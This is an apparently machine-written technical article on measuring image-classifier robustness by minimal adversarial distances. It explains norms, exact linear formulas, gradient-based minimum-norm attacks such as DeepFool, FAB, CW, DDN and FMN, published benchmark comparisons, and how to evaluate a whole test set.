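# Measuring the robustness of classifiers by minimal adversarial distances: robustness curves and class-by-class maps

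## What a minimal adversarial distance is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "truck", or e-mails into spam and legitimate mail. Neural network classifiers do this well on ordinary inputs, but they can fail on inputs that someone has deliberately altered, sometimes so slightly that a person sees no difference. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. The minimal adversarial distance of an input is the size of the smallest alteration that makes the classifier answer wrongly. If the distance is small, the classifier's answer is easy to overturn. Researchers can use the distances for all the images in a test set to compare whole networks, or to see which classes a network keeps far apart and which it barely separates.

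### Scores, boundaries and norms

A classifier takes an image as a list x of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes a score for each class k, called the logit fₖ(x), and outputs the class with the highest logit. This divides the space of possible inputs into regions with one output class each, separated by the decision boundary. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines this boundary as the set of points where the two highest logits tie. An adversarial example is an input x + δ, where δ is a list of n changes that moves x across the boundary.

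How large δ is depends on the rule for measuring it. Researchers mostly use four rules and call them all norms, although ℓ0 does not meet the mathematical definition of one. Take a change to three values, (0.3, 0, −0.4):

- ℓ0 is the number of altered values, here 2.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.7.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length, here √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, here 0.4.

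The choice of norm affects what the smallest change looks like. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) report in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that minimal ℓ∞ changes are faint and alter every value, while minimal ℓ1 changes are sparse and in the extreme case alter a single value. Minimal ℓ2 changes lie between the two.

Sizes in different norms are also not comparable, so a distance can be interpreted only if its norm is known. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255 produces a change of size 0.031 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1.

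### The definition

Let s be the true class of x (s for "source"). The minimal adversarial distance is the solution of an optimisation problem:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ₚ, subject to

(1) fₖ(x + δ) ≥ fₛ(x + δ) for some class k ≠ s,

(2) x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Condition (1) requires that some wrong class score at least as high as the true one. By convention, a tie counts as an error, which keeps the minimum well defined; in practice an attacker needs a slightly larger perturbation. Condition (2) keeps the perturbed image valid, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. If the classifier already gets x wrong, δ = 0 satisfies both conditions, so the distance is 0.

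This is the untargeted problem, since any wrong class counts. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to the true label. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses the label the network predicts, so misclassified images also have a positive distance. The two definitions agree on correctly classified images. Other names for the quantity include "robustness at x", "robustness radius" and "minimum distortion".

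In the targeted problem, the input must be misclassified as a chosen target class t, so condition (1) becomes fₜ(x + δ) ≥ fₖ(x + δ) for every class k. The untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted distances over all wrong classes.

The targeted problem came first for neural networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" and looked for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes a network assign a chosen label to an image, while keeping the pixels in [0, 1]. They could only approximate the minimum, but even the distances they found were small. On MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they attacked a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Changes with a root mean square of 0.058 per pixel (an ℓ2 length of about 1.6) reduced its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise with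 a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network, and noise of 0.3 caused 5%. One can therefore learn very little about the minimal distance by testing with random noise, because that distance depends on the single worst direction.

### Distance and accuracy at a fixed budget

Most published evaluations instead fix a budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and report the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under every change within that budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known public leaderboard of this kind. It ranks image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run one after another. Its budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

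An input is robust at budget ε if and only if its minimal adversarial distance is greater than ε. The distances of all inputs therefore determine the robust accuracy at every budget, and a robustness curve plots that accuracy against the budget. The distances can't be recovered from the robust accuracy at a single budget, which gives only the share of inputs whose distance is greater than that budget.

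Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give an example of how robust accuracy at a fixed budget can hide a difference between classifiers. Suppose one classifier withstands every change up to just below the budget, but no further, on every test input, and another has no robustness at all. Both have a robust accuracy of 0%, although their average adversarial distances differ greatly.

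Croce and colleagues take their values of the budget ε from earlier work, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same after any permitted change. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, reply that this reason would support other values just as well, and suspect that the usual ones are purely empirical. One budget they examined was clearly too high. Earlier work had set it at 0.5 for a perceptual distance, which compares two images by the internal features a trained network computes from them. On all 85 images that Liang and colleagues tried, they found successful changes much smaller than that. A competent attack with a budget of 0.5 would therefore succeed every time, and the score could not be used to tell the images apart.

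Still, a fixed budget is the more natural model of some attackers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied malicious PDF files that must evade a detector. They argued that a file that only just crosses the boundary is a poor attack, because the defender can block it by adjusting the detection threshold slightly. A sensible attacker instead looks for the most confident error within a maximum distance. Their method worked on non-linear classifiers, whereas earlier work on evasion had handled only linear and "convex-inducing" ones. They increased the maximum distance to simulate increasingly pessimistic scenarios, so even this early fixed-budget work did not rest on one value of ε. It covered only two classes; *Wild Patterns* (2017) presents the extension to many, and calls untargeted and targeted attacks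 "error-generic" and "error-specific" evasion.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, fₖ(x) = ⟨wₖ, x⟩ + bₖ. Here wₖ is the weight vector of class k, bₖ is the constant, and ⟨wₖ, x⟩ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of wₖ and x. We can work out the distance for such a classifier by hand, starting with a single wrong class t and ignoring the limits on pixel values for now.

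1. At x the true class leads by the gap g = fₛ(x) − fₜ(x).
2. Adding δ changes the gap by ⟨wₛ − wₜ, δ⟩. To close it, this term must be −g or lower.
3. A change of size 1 can lower the gap by at most some fixed amount. That amount is the dual norm of the weight difference, ‖wₛ − wₜ‖∗. A change of size r can lower the gap by at most r times as much.
4. The smallest change that closes the gap therefore has size

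‖δ‖ = (fₛ(x) − fₜ(x)) / ‖wₛ − wₜ‖∗.

Step 3 is Hölder's inequality, and some δ always attains the maximum, so the result is exact. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, because an ℓ∞ limit lets every value move by the full amount, so all the weights add up. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, because the most effective change under an ℓ1 limit moves only the value with the largest weight. This result does not cover ℓ0. Without pixel limits, moving one value far enough will nearly always flip a linear classifier, so the ℓ0 distance is nearly always 1 and gives little information.

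The formula gives the distance to the plane on which classes s and t have equal scores. The untargeted distance is the smallest of these distances over all wrong classes t. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region where s scores highest as a polyhedron whose faces are formed by these planes, so the shortest way out is through the nearest face.

Here is a case with two input values and three classes. The weights are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), the constants are 0, and the input is (3, 1), which belongs to class A. The logits are 3, 1 and −4, so the classifier is right. The gap to B is 2 and the weight difference A − B is (1, −1), with an ℓ2 length of √2. This puts the A–B boundary 2/√2 = 1.41 away. For C the gap is 7 and the weight difference is (2, 1), of length √5, which gives 3.13. The other norms need only a different denominator:

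| Norm | To the A–B boundary | To the A–C boundary | True targeted distance to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 3.13 | 3.13 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

In every row, the untargeted distance is the figure for B. More than one change can be the smallest. In ℓ1, for example, the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) all lie on the A–B boundary at distance 2. The distance is the same whichever of these points an attack finds, which Liang and colleagues list as one of its advantages as a measure.

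The ℓ1 row differs from the others in the last column. The first value has the larger weight in A − C, so the smallest ℓ1 change that reaches the A–C boundary lowers only that value, by 3.5, and ends at (−0.5, 1). A and C tie there with logits of −0.5, but B has a logit of 1, so the input is classified as B rather than C.

An input with values x₁ and x₂ reaches C when C scores at least as high as A, which requires 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and at least as high as B, which requires x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities and dividing by three gives x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. This sum is 4 at the start, and an ℓ1 change of size r can lower it by at most r, so reaching C requires a change of size at least 4. The change (−3, −1) has size 4 and leads to the origin, where both conditions hold.

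The distance to a pairwise boundary is thus only a lower bound on the targeted distance, because the target has to beat every other class, while the formula compares it only with the true class. B did not affect the results in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rows, but we can't assume the other classes will be irrelevant when there are ten or a thousand of them. A table of class pairs filled with boundary distances may therefore make some classes look closer than they are. The untargeted distance doesn't have this problem, since landing in B also counts as an error. Scionis and colleagues accept any misclassification even when they run a targeted attack, because they use the target only to guide the search.

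The formula also no longer holds in general once the pixel limits are restored. Hein and Andriushchenko show that for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ a short algorithm can still compute the exact distance to a pairwise boundary, mainly by sorting the n input values. The limits can change the distance by a sizeable amount. Shrinking the example tenfold puts the input at (0.3, 0.1), inside the permitted square. The formula now gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.233 to the A–C boundary, but the point it reaches has a negative second value. Within the square, A and C tie only at the corner (0, 0), which is 0.3 away.

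### Why deep networks have no such formula

Step 2 of the derivation fails for a deep network. The gap between two logits does not change at a fixed rate as the input moves, because the effective weight of each pixel depends on the values of the other pixels. The region of a class is therefore not a polyhedron, and its boundary bends.

The linear formula still holds locally for a common type of network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear within each of many small patches of input space, with different weights in each patch. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) compare the distance from x to the edge of its patch with the distance to the nearest decision boundary, calculated from that patch's weights. If the decision boundary is nearer,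 the formula's answer is exact for the whole network. Otherwise, the distance to the edge is only a lower bound, because different weights apply beyond it. In normally trained networks, the patches are too small for this bound to be useful. By training networks to have larger patches, they could compute the exact distance for as many as 99% of the test points on one dataset, and for fewer on others.

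Hein and Andriushchenko get a lower bound for smooth networks in a similar way, but they replace the fixed rate of step 3 with the steepest rate anywhere in a ball around x.

Neither method gives the minimal distance for an arbitrary network and input. Computing it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time, and exact solvers do not scale to large networks with ordinary training. In practice, researchers run attacks that search for a small successful change. The size of the smallest one they find is called the found distance. It is never smaller than the minimal distance, so a weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

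## Attacks that search for the smallest change

Almost every attack that searches for a small distance uses the network's gradient. To follow how, let the gap be the lead of the true class over the best wrong class:

g(x) = fₛ(x) − max fₖ(x), with the maximum taken over all classes k ≠ s.

The gap is positive when the classifier is right and zero or negative when it is wrong. Its gradient ∇g(x) gives, for each of the n input values, the rate at which the gap changes as that value increases. Computing the gap takes one forward pass through the network, and computing the gradient takes one backward pass. Each pass counts as one query, the usual unit for measuring an attack's computation. An attack that makes 1,000 steps, with one forward and one backward pass per step, therefore uses 2,000 queries.

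Moving against the gradient closes the gap but doesn't limit the size of the change. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that gradient descent can't directly find the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, because that condition is either true or false and so has no slope to follow. The families of attacks differ mainly in how they work around this problem.

### Repeated linearisation

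DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, applies the formula for linear classifiers over and over. It starts at x₀ = x and repeats these steps:

1. For each wrong class k, compute the lead fₛ(xᵢ) − fₖ(xᵢ) and the gradient difference wₖ = ∇fₖ(xᵢ) − ∇fₛ(xᵢ).
2. Divide each lead by ‖wₖ‖₂ and pick the class l with the smallest result. This is the nearest boundary if the network is linear.
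3. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + wₗ · (fₛ(xᵢ) − fₗ(xᵢ)) / ‖wₗ‖₂².
4. Stop when the label changes. Since the steps often end on the boundary itself, multiply the total change by 1.02 to get across.

In the linear example of the first section, with the input (3, 1), the nearest class is B, which trails A by 2. Its gradient difference is (−1, 1), with a squared length of 2. The step is therefore (−1, 1) · 2/2 = (−1, 1). This single step leads to (2, 2), exactly on the boundary, where A and B both score 2, and the true distance is 1.41. Multiplying the step by 1.02 moves the point to (1.98, 2.02), which belongs to class B, and gives a distance of 1.44.

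On a curved boundary one step isn't enough. Take two classes whose gap is g(x) = x₁² + x₂, so that the boundary is a parabola, and start from the input (1, 1), again without pixel limits:

| Step | Point | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| 2 | (−0.02, 0.05) | 0.05 |
| 3 | (−0.02, 0.00) | 0.000004 |

Each step falls short because the gap closes more slowly further on than the slope at the current point predicts. After three steps the point is practically on the boundary, 1.43 from the input. But the nearest boundary point, (0.31, −0.10), is 1.30 from the input, so DeepFool has gone 10% too far. Each step took the shortest way to the boundary from the current point, without accounting for the distance from the original input. Where the gap closes faster than the slope predicts, the last step can also land well beyond the boundary, and DeepFool keeps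 that point because the label has changed.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that their algorithm is greedy and may miss the minimum. It is very fast, though, and usually needed fewer than three steps. On one CIFAR-10 network it took 1.1 seconds per image, against more than 50 seconds for the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues, and found slightly smaller changes. Each step needs gradients for all the classes, which takes a lot of computation when there are a thousand. The same scheme works for other norms. For ℓ∞, step 2 divides by ‖wₖ‖₁ and step 3 moves every value by the same amount, (fₛ(xᵢ) − fₗ(xᵢ)) / ‖wₗ‖₁, in the direction of the sign of wₗ.

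Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, correct DeepFool's drift. Their attack, FAB, linearises the boundary at the current point xᵢ as before, but projects two points onto it: the current point and the original input x. Let u be the change that takes xᵢ to the linearised boundary, and v the change that takes x there. The next point is a mixture of the two:

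xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xᵢ + ηu) + α(x + ηv), clipped to [0, 1]ⁿ,

α = min(‖u‖ / (‖u‖ + ‖v‖), α_max).

The factor η is slightly above 1 and helps move the point across the boundary. The weight α sets how strongly the point is pulled towards the original input x. It is small when xᵢ is close to the boundary, because the linearisation is accurate near xᵢ and less accurate near x.

In the parabola example, the point after one step is (0.2, 0.6). Projecting it gives (−0.02, 0.05), which is DeepFool's next point. Projecting the original input gives (0.53, −0.17). The true nearest point lies close to the line between these two projections, so a mixture of them is a better choice than DeepFool's point.

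FAB also keeps searching after its first success. Whenever it reaches a misclassified point, it records the point if it is the closest to x so far, then moves a tenth of the way back towards x. This lets it follow the decision boundary towards x and find smaller and smaller changes. A final search along the line to x, using three forward passes, reduces the smallest change further. In an ℓ∞ test on an adversarially trained MNIST network, the pull towards x alone improved on DeepFool. When the backward move was added to both versions, the one with the pull still did better.

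DeepFool ignores the pixel limits during the projection and clips afterwards, while FAB projects exactly within the permitted range. In the shrunken example with the input (0.3, 0.1), DeepFool's clipped ℓ∞ step towards the A–C boundary ends at (0.067, 0), where A still leads, while FAB's exact projection reaches the tie at (0, 0).

FAB works for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and needs two forward passes and one backward pass per step. It has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the logits by a constant does not affect its result, since the lead and the gradient scale by the same factor. This protects it from one form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attack although small adversarial changes exist. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* that FAB computes boundary estimates for every output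 class, so it becomes slow when there are many classes. It also cannot aim at one named class. Its "targeted" version tries several classes in turn and keeps the closest misclassification into any class.

The Brendel–Bethge attack (BB) also follows the boundary, but starts on the other side, from an image that the network already assigns to a wrong class. It moves this image close to the boundary with ten steps of binary search, then along the boundary towards x, solving a small optimisation problem at every step. It covers all four norms. The need for a starting point can be a serious weakness. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, one widely used version found an adversarial example for only about 40% of CIFAR-10 inputs.

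### Penalty methods

Penalty methods replace the strict condition with a price for being classified correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known one, usually called CW. For ℓ2 it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, g(x + δ)),

where c > 0 is a constant. The targeted version replaces g with the lead of the best other class over the target. The second term is zero as soon as the attack has succeeded, after which only the size of the change matters.

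The result depends heavily on c. In the linear example, the gap is 2 and a change of length r reduces it by r√2, so the attack minimises r² + c(2 − r√2) until the gap is closed. With c = 1 the minimum is at r = 0.71, which moves the point only halfway to the boundary, to (2.5, 1.5), so it is still in class A. With c = 2 the minimum is at r = 1.41, exactly on the boundary. Any larger c has the same minimum in this example, but gradient descent then gives more weight to reaching the boundary and less to keeping the change small. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger changes.

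They therefore use a form of binary search to find the smallest c that works, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. The pseudo-code in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) also keeps the smallest successful change across all the values of c, so a poor last round doesn't replace a better earlier result. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of what the best c gave in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

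Carlini and Wagner keep pixel values within their limits by optimising a new variable w and setting x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. They also compared seven loss functions for the second term and found that the worst produced changes three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the usual choice until then. No single c suits the whole path with cross-entropy, because its slope is very small near the original image and much larger near the boundary.

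CW has versions for ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its main problem is how much computation it needs. In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 400,000 queries per image at two passes per step. With far fewer steps, CW often finds a change much larger than necessary.

ALMA, which Rony, Granger and colleagues published in 2021, avoids the outer search by adjusting the price during a single run. The idea starts from the Lagrangian ‖δ‖ + μ · g(x + δ), in which the multiplier μ ≥ 0 takes the place of c. On a linear classifier with weight difference w, each unit of distance in the best direction changes the Lagrangian by 1 − μ‖w‖∗. If μ is below 1/‖w‖∗, the best change is no change at all, and if μ is above it, a larger change is always better. An augmented Lagrangian removes this jump with a squared term. In its textbook form, the attack takes gradient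 steps on δ to lower

‖δ‖ + [max(0, μ + ρ · g(x + δ))² − μ²] / (2ρ)

and updates the multiplier by

μ ← max(0, μ + ρ · g(x + δ)).

Here ρ > 0 controls how strongly the attack reacts to the gap. The multiplier rises while the classifier's prediction is correct and falls once it is wrong. ALMA, which handles ℓ1 and ℓ2, uses a smoothed version of this scheme and updates δ and μ together, using one forward and one backward pass per step. The multiplier takes time to settle, so a run that stops early can return a poor distance. Under ℓ2, Scionis and colleagues gave ALMA its full 1,000 queries at every budget they tried, while most of the other basic runs used fewer at the lowest budget.

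Matyasko and Chau's primal-dual gradient descent (PDGD), also from 2021, is simpler. In outline, it descends on the change and ascends on the multiplier λ:

δ ← δ − a · ∇(‖δ‖₂ + λ · g(x + δ)),

λ ← max(0, λ + b · g(x + δ)),

where a and b are step sizes. This suits ℓ2, whose slope is well defined everywhere except at zero. The other norms have kinks, and ℓ0 is flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps. For these, the proximal version (PDPGD) first takes a step on the gap alone and then applies an operator that shrinks the result:

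δ ← prox(δ − aλ · ∇g(x + δ)).

For ℓ1, the operator sets values with magnitude below a to zero and moves the rest towards zero by a. This keeps most values at exactly zero, which plain gradient steps would rarely do. For ℓ0, the operator sets values with magnitude below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

PDPGD works with all four norms and uses one forward and one backward pass per step, but its ℓ0 version is unreliable. In tests by Cinà and colleagues, that version needed far larger changes than the best ℓ0 attacks. Scionis and colleagues replaced its threshold rule with a smoother one to get sparser changes.

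### An adaptive radius

A third approach keeps the change within a radius ε and adjusts the radius as the attack goes along. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues proposed it in 2019 as the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN). Each step has two parts:

1. Take a gradient step of fixed length towards misclassification.
2. Set ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the current point is misclassified and ε ← (1 + γ)ε if it is not, then rescale δ to have length exactly ε.

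The gradient thus determines only the direction of the change, while the successes and failures of the attack determine its length. DDN has no penalty weight to tune and needs only one forward and one backward pass per step, but it requires a starting value for ε and works only for ℓ2. Pintor and colleagues explain that rescaling to the full radius at every step is a problem in other norms, especially sparse ones, because it keeps the attack from exploring nearby changes. Because γ is fixed, the radius also keeps oscillating around the boundary.

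Their own attack, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), deals with these problems and extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It chooses the radius at step k by one of three rules:

- No success so far: εₖ = ‖δ‖ + g(x + δ) / ‖∇g(x + δ)‖∗.
- The current point fails, but an earlier one succeeded: εₖ = (1 + γₖ) εₖ₋₁.
- The current point succeeds: εₖ = the smaller of (1 − γₖ) εₖ₋₁ and the smallest successful size so far.

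The first rule is the linear distance formula again, so the attack jumps straight to where the boundary should be. After that it moves in and out across the boundary with shrinking swings, because γₖ decays over the K steps of the run:

γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(kπ/K)).

Once it has a radius, FMN updates the change itself:

δ ← δ − αₖ · ∇g(x + δ) / ‖∇g(x + δ)‖₂.

It then projects δ onto the set of changes of size at most εₖ and clips x + δ to the permitted pixel values. For ℓ∞, the projection limits each value of δ to between −εₖ and εₖ. For ℓ2, it scales δ down to length εₖ if δ is longer than that. For ℓ0, it keeps the εₖ largest values and sets the others to zero. The step size αₖ decays on the same schedule as γₖ.

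FMN needs one forward and one backward pass per step. It can start from the original input or from an image of another class, and a targeted run needs only the targeted gap. It is weakest at the start of a run. Pintor and colleagues suspect that, on some networks with strong defences, noisy gradients and flat regions around the clean image slow the first steps.

Scionis and colleagues introduced the newest of these attacks, APGDmin, in 2026. It adapts Auto-PGD (APGD), a fixed-budget attack with an automatic step size, to search for the smallest change. It takes its first radius from the linear estimate, as FMN does, then shrinks the radius after a success and enlarges it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At certain checkpoints, the attack also halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example found so far.

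APGDmin covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For ℓ1, it changes only some of the pixel values at each step and projects exactly onto the set of changes that satisfy both the radius and the pixel limits. Scionis and colleagues ran it for 500 steps, or 1,000 queries. A single run can still end in a poor local solution. Under ℓ∞, they spent more of the extra queries on new random starting points than on longer runs.

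### Sparse changes

The ℓ0 norm needs special treatment. Reducing a change from 0.3 to 0.2 does not affect the count of altered values, so the gradient of the count is zero and gives no hint which values to drop. Older attacks choose pixels greedily, as the saliency-map attack of 2015 does. The σ-zero attack, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

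‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The sum is therefore close to the true count when every change is either large or zero, and it has a slope everywhere in between.

At each step, σ-zero lowers the sum of two terms: the positive part of the gap, and this approximate count divided by n. It then sets every change below a threshold τ to zero. After a success it raises τ, which sets more changes to zero, and after a failure it lowers τ so that more changes are kept. The threshold plays the same role as the radius in DDN and FMN.

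Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and the attack works only for ℓ0. As in any search over sets of pixels, an early choice can lead to a larger set than necessary. Scionis and colleagues divided 4,000 queries among ℓ0 attacks, giving 800 to the basic run of σ-zero and 2,400 to repeats of it from random starting points. They chose this division using a procedure that rewards improvement per query, so the repeats evidently find smaller sets.

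### Getting a distance from a fixed-budget attack

An attack that works at a fixed budget can also yield a distance. For ℓ∞, projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

δ ← δ − a · sign(∇g(x + δ)),

and after each step limits every value to the range from −ε to ε and to valid pixels. The outcome at one ε is only success or failure. To find the smallest ε that succeeds, Cinà and colleagues run the attack ten times per image. They start at 1/255 for ℓ∞, 1 for ℓ2, 10 for ℓ1 and 100 for ℓ0. They double ε after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one value that fails and one that works, and then bisect the interval between them.

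Suppose the attack fails on an image at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and succeeds at 8/255. This uses four of the ten runs. Each of the other six halves the interval between 4/255 and 8/255, until it is 0.06/255 wide. But the ten runs share 2,000 queries, so each gets only 200, or about 100 steps.

The method works only with the norms supported by the attack it uses. Whenever the attack fails, the search moves to a larger ε, so if the attack failed for a reason other than ε being too small, the distance found is too large. On some datasets, for example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not get the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε, to fool the network on every image even with a very large ε. Restarts can also make the results worse. Cinà and colleagues attribute the poor ℓ1 result of one version of APGD to its default of five starting points at each ε, which used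 up its queries before it could test smaller values of ε.

Decision-based attacks use only the label that a classifier outputs, not its logits or gradients. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and gradually moves it towards the original image. It proposes random moves near the decision boundary and rejects any that restore the correct label. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), its results are comparable to those of DeepFool and CW, and gradient masking does not stop it because it uses no gradients. But it may need hundreds of thousands of updates to find a good adversarial example. For a researcher with full access to the network, it is mainly useful as a check when the gradients seem unreliable.

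### How the attacks compare

Pintor and colleagues tested FMN against FAB, CW, BB and DDN in 2021. They used four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, six of the seven with some form of robust training, and 1,000 test images from each dataset. Each run allowed at least 1,000 forward passes. They tried 10 to 16 combinations of settings and starting points per image. They reported median distances both for the best combination on each image and for one setting across all images.

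The table gives their untargeted ℓ2 results for two networks that Madry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks. "Passes" is the number of forward passes an attack needed to come within 10% of its result after 1,000 passes.

| Attack | MNIST, best per image | MNIST, one setting | MNIST, passes | CIFAR-10, best per image | CIFAR-10, one setting | CIFAR-10, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 1.36 | 1.59 | 60 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 18 |
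| CW | 4.22 | 5.15 | 799 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 67 |
| BB | 1.34 | 1.82 | 24 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 22 |
| DDN | 1.71 | 2.01 | 136 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 13 |
| FMN | 1.23 | 1.42 | 94 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 28 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of attack made little difference once the settings were tuned for each image. On MNIST, CW found a median distance more than three times as large as FMN's. BB converged fastest there, but to a slightly larger distance, so a flat curve doesn't show that an attack has reached the minimum.

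The gaps were much wider in ℓ1. On the same MNIST network, with one setting for all images, the median distance was 4.18 for FMN, 49.83 for BB and 225.7 for FAB. But DDN did better than FMN in ℓ2 on the MNIST network with the strongest robustness claim, with a median distance of 0.79 against 0.94, even with the best settings for each image. BB also did slightly better than FMN in ℓ∞ on two MNIST networks.

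Pintor and colleagues also compared FMN with PGD on two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images and 1,000 queries each. On ResNet18 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN fooled the network on 65.8% of images and PGD on 61.7%. FMN did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth, although PGD, as a fixed-budget attack, should do best when the budget is known in advance.

The attacks' designers ran these tests themselves, and later comparisons gave different results. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks with their default settings and a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes. In ℓ2, DDN came first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with FMN slightly behind. This agrees with the last columns of the table, where DDN is level with FMN on CIFAR-10 when all images share one setting. In ℓ0, σ-zero was clearly better than FMN. In ℓ1, PDPGD and APGD led. In ℓ∞, the leader was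 a version of APGD that uses the search on ε and targets several wrong classes in turn. No attack was the best on every input, which is why Scionis and colleagues now combine several.

Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise or project the gradient, so that its size does not determine the step length, and that none of them keeps the step size fixed. CW and DeepFool each lack at least one of these features, which may partly explain why they perform poorly when queries are limited.

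The table below draws on both comparisons and on the attack pool of Scionis and colleagues. The figure for a quick estimate comes from the three CIFAR-10 networks of Pintor and colleagues. On those networks, each attack named came within 10% of its own final result in at most 85 forward passes, or 170 queries. FMN needed up to 631 forward passes on the hardest MNIST network.

| Norm | Quick estimate, under 200 queries per run | Careful search, 1,000 to 2,000 queries per run | What to watch for |
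|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | FMN | σ-zero, repeated from several starting points | PDPGD with its original threshold rule finds changes that are far too large |
| ℓ1 | FMN | PDPGD or APGDmin | FAB and BB can be far off with one setting for all images |
| ℓ2 | DDN | DDN, PDGD or ALMA | CW needs many more queries than this |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | APGDmin, or APGD with a search on ε | Restarts at every ε can use up the queries |

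## Running the attack over a whole test set

A found distance describes one image. To describe a network, researchers attack many images and record a distance for each:

1. Draw the images and save the list, so that the same ones can serve for every network.
2. Classify each unaltered image. If the network gets it wrong, record a distance of 0 and the class it output, and leave the image out of the attack.
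3. Attack the remaining images in batches.
4. For each image, keep the smallest successful change from the whole run, across all attacks and starting points.
5. Classify the stored adversarial examples once more and recompute their distances.
6. Log the distance, the wrong class reached and the number of queries.
7. Where the attack found no successful change up to the cap, log "larger than the cap". The cap is the largest distance that the measurement covers.

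### Drawing the images

The number of images limits the precision of the result. If the true robust accuracy at some budget is p, the accuracy measured on n randomly drawn images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 50%, 95% of draws give a value within about 10 percentage points of p with 100 images, 3 points with 1,000 and 1 point with 10,000. Cinà and colleagues attacked all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and a random 5,000 from the validation set of ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 images for each combination of network and norm.

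Results for single classes are less precise. A random 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 contain about 100 of each class, although 85 or 115 would not be unusual. Drawing exactly 100 per class removes this variation, but the margin of error for one class is still about 10 percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a balanced draw of 1,000 images is enough for a curve of the whole network, but it has only one image per class, which is too few to compare classes. If the test set is unbalanced, a balanced draw gives rare classes too much influence on the overall average, so each class needs a weight equal to its share of the test set.

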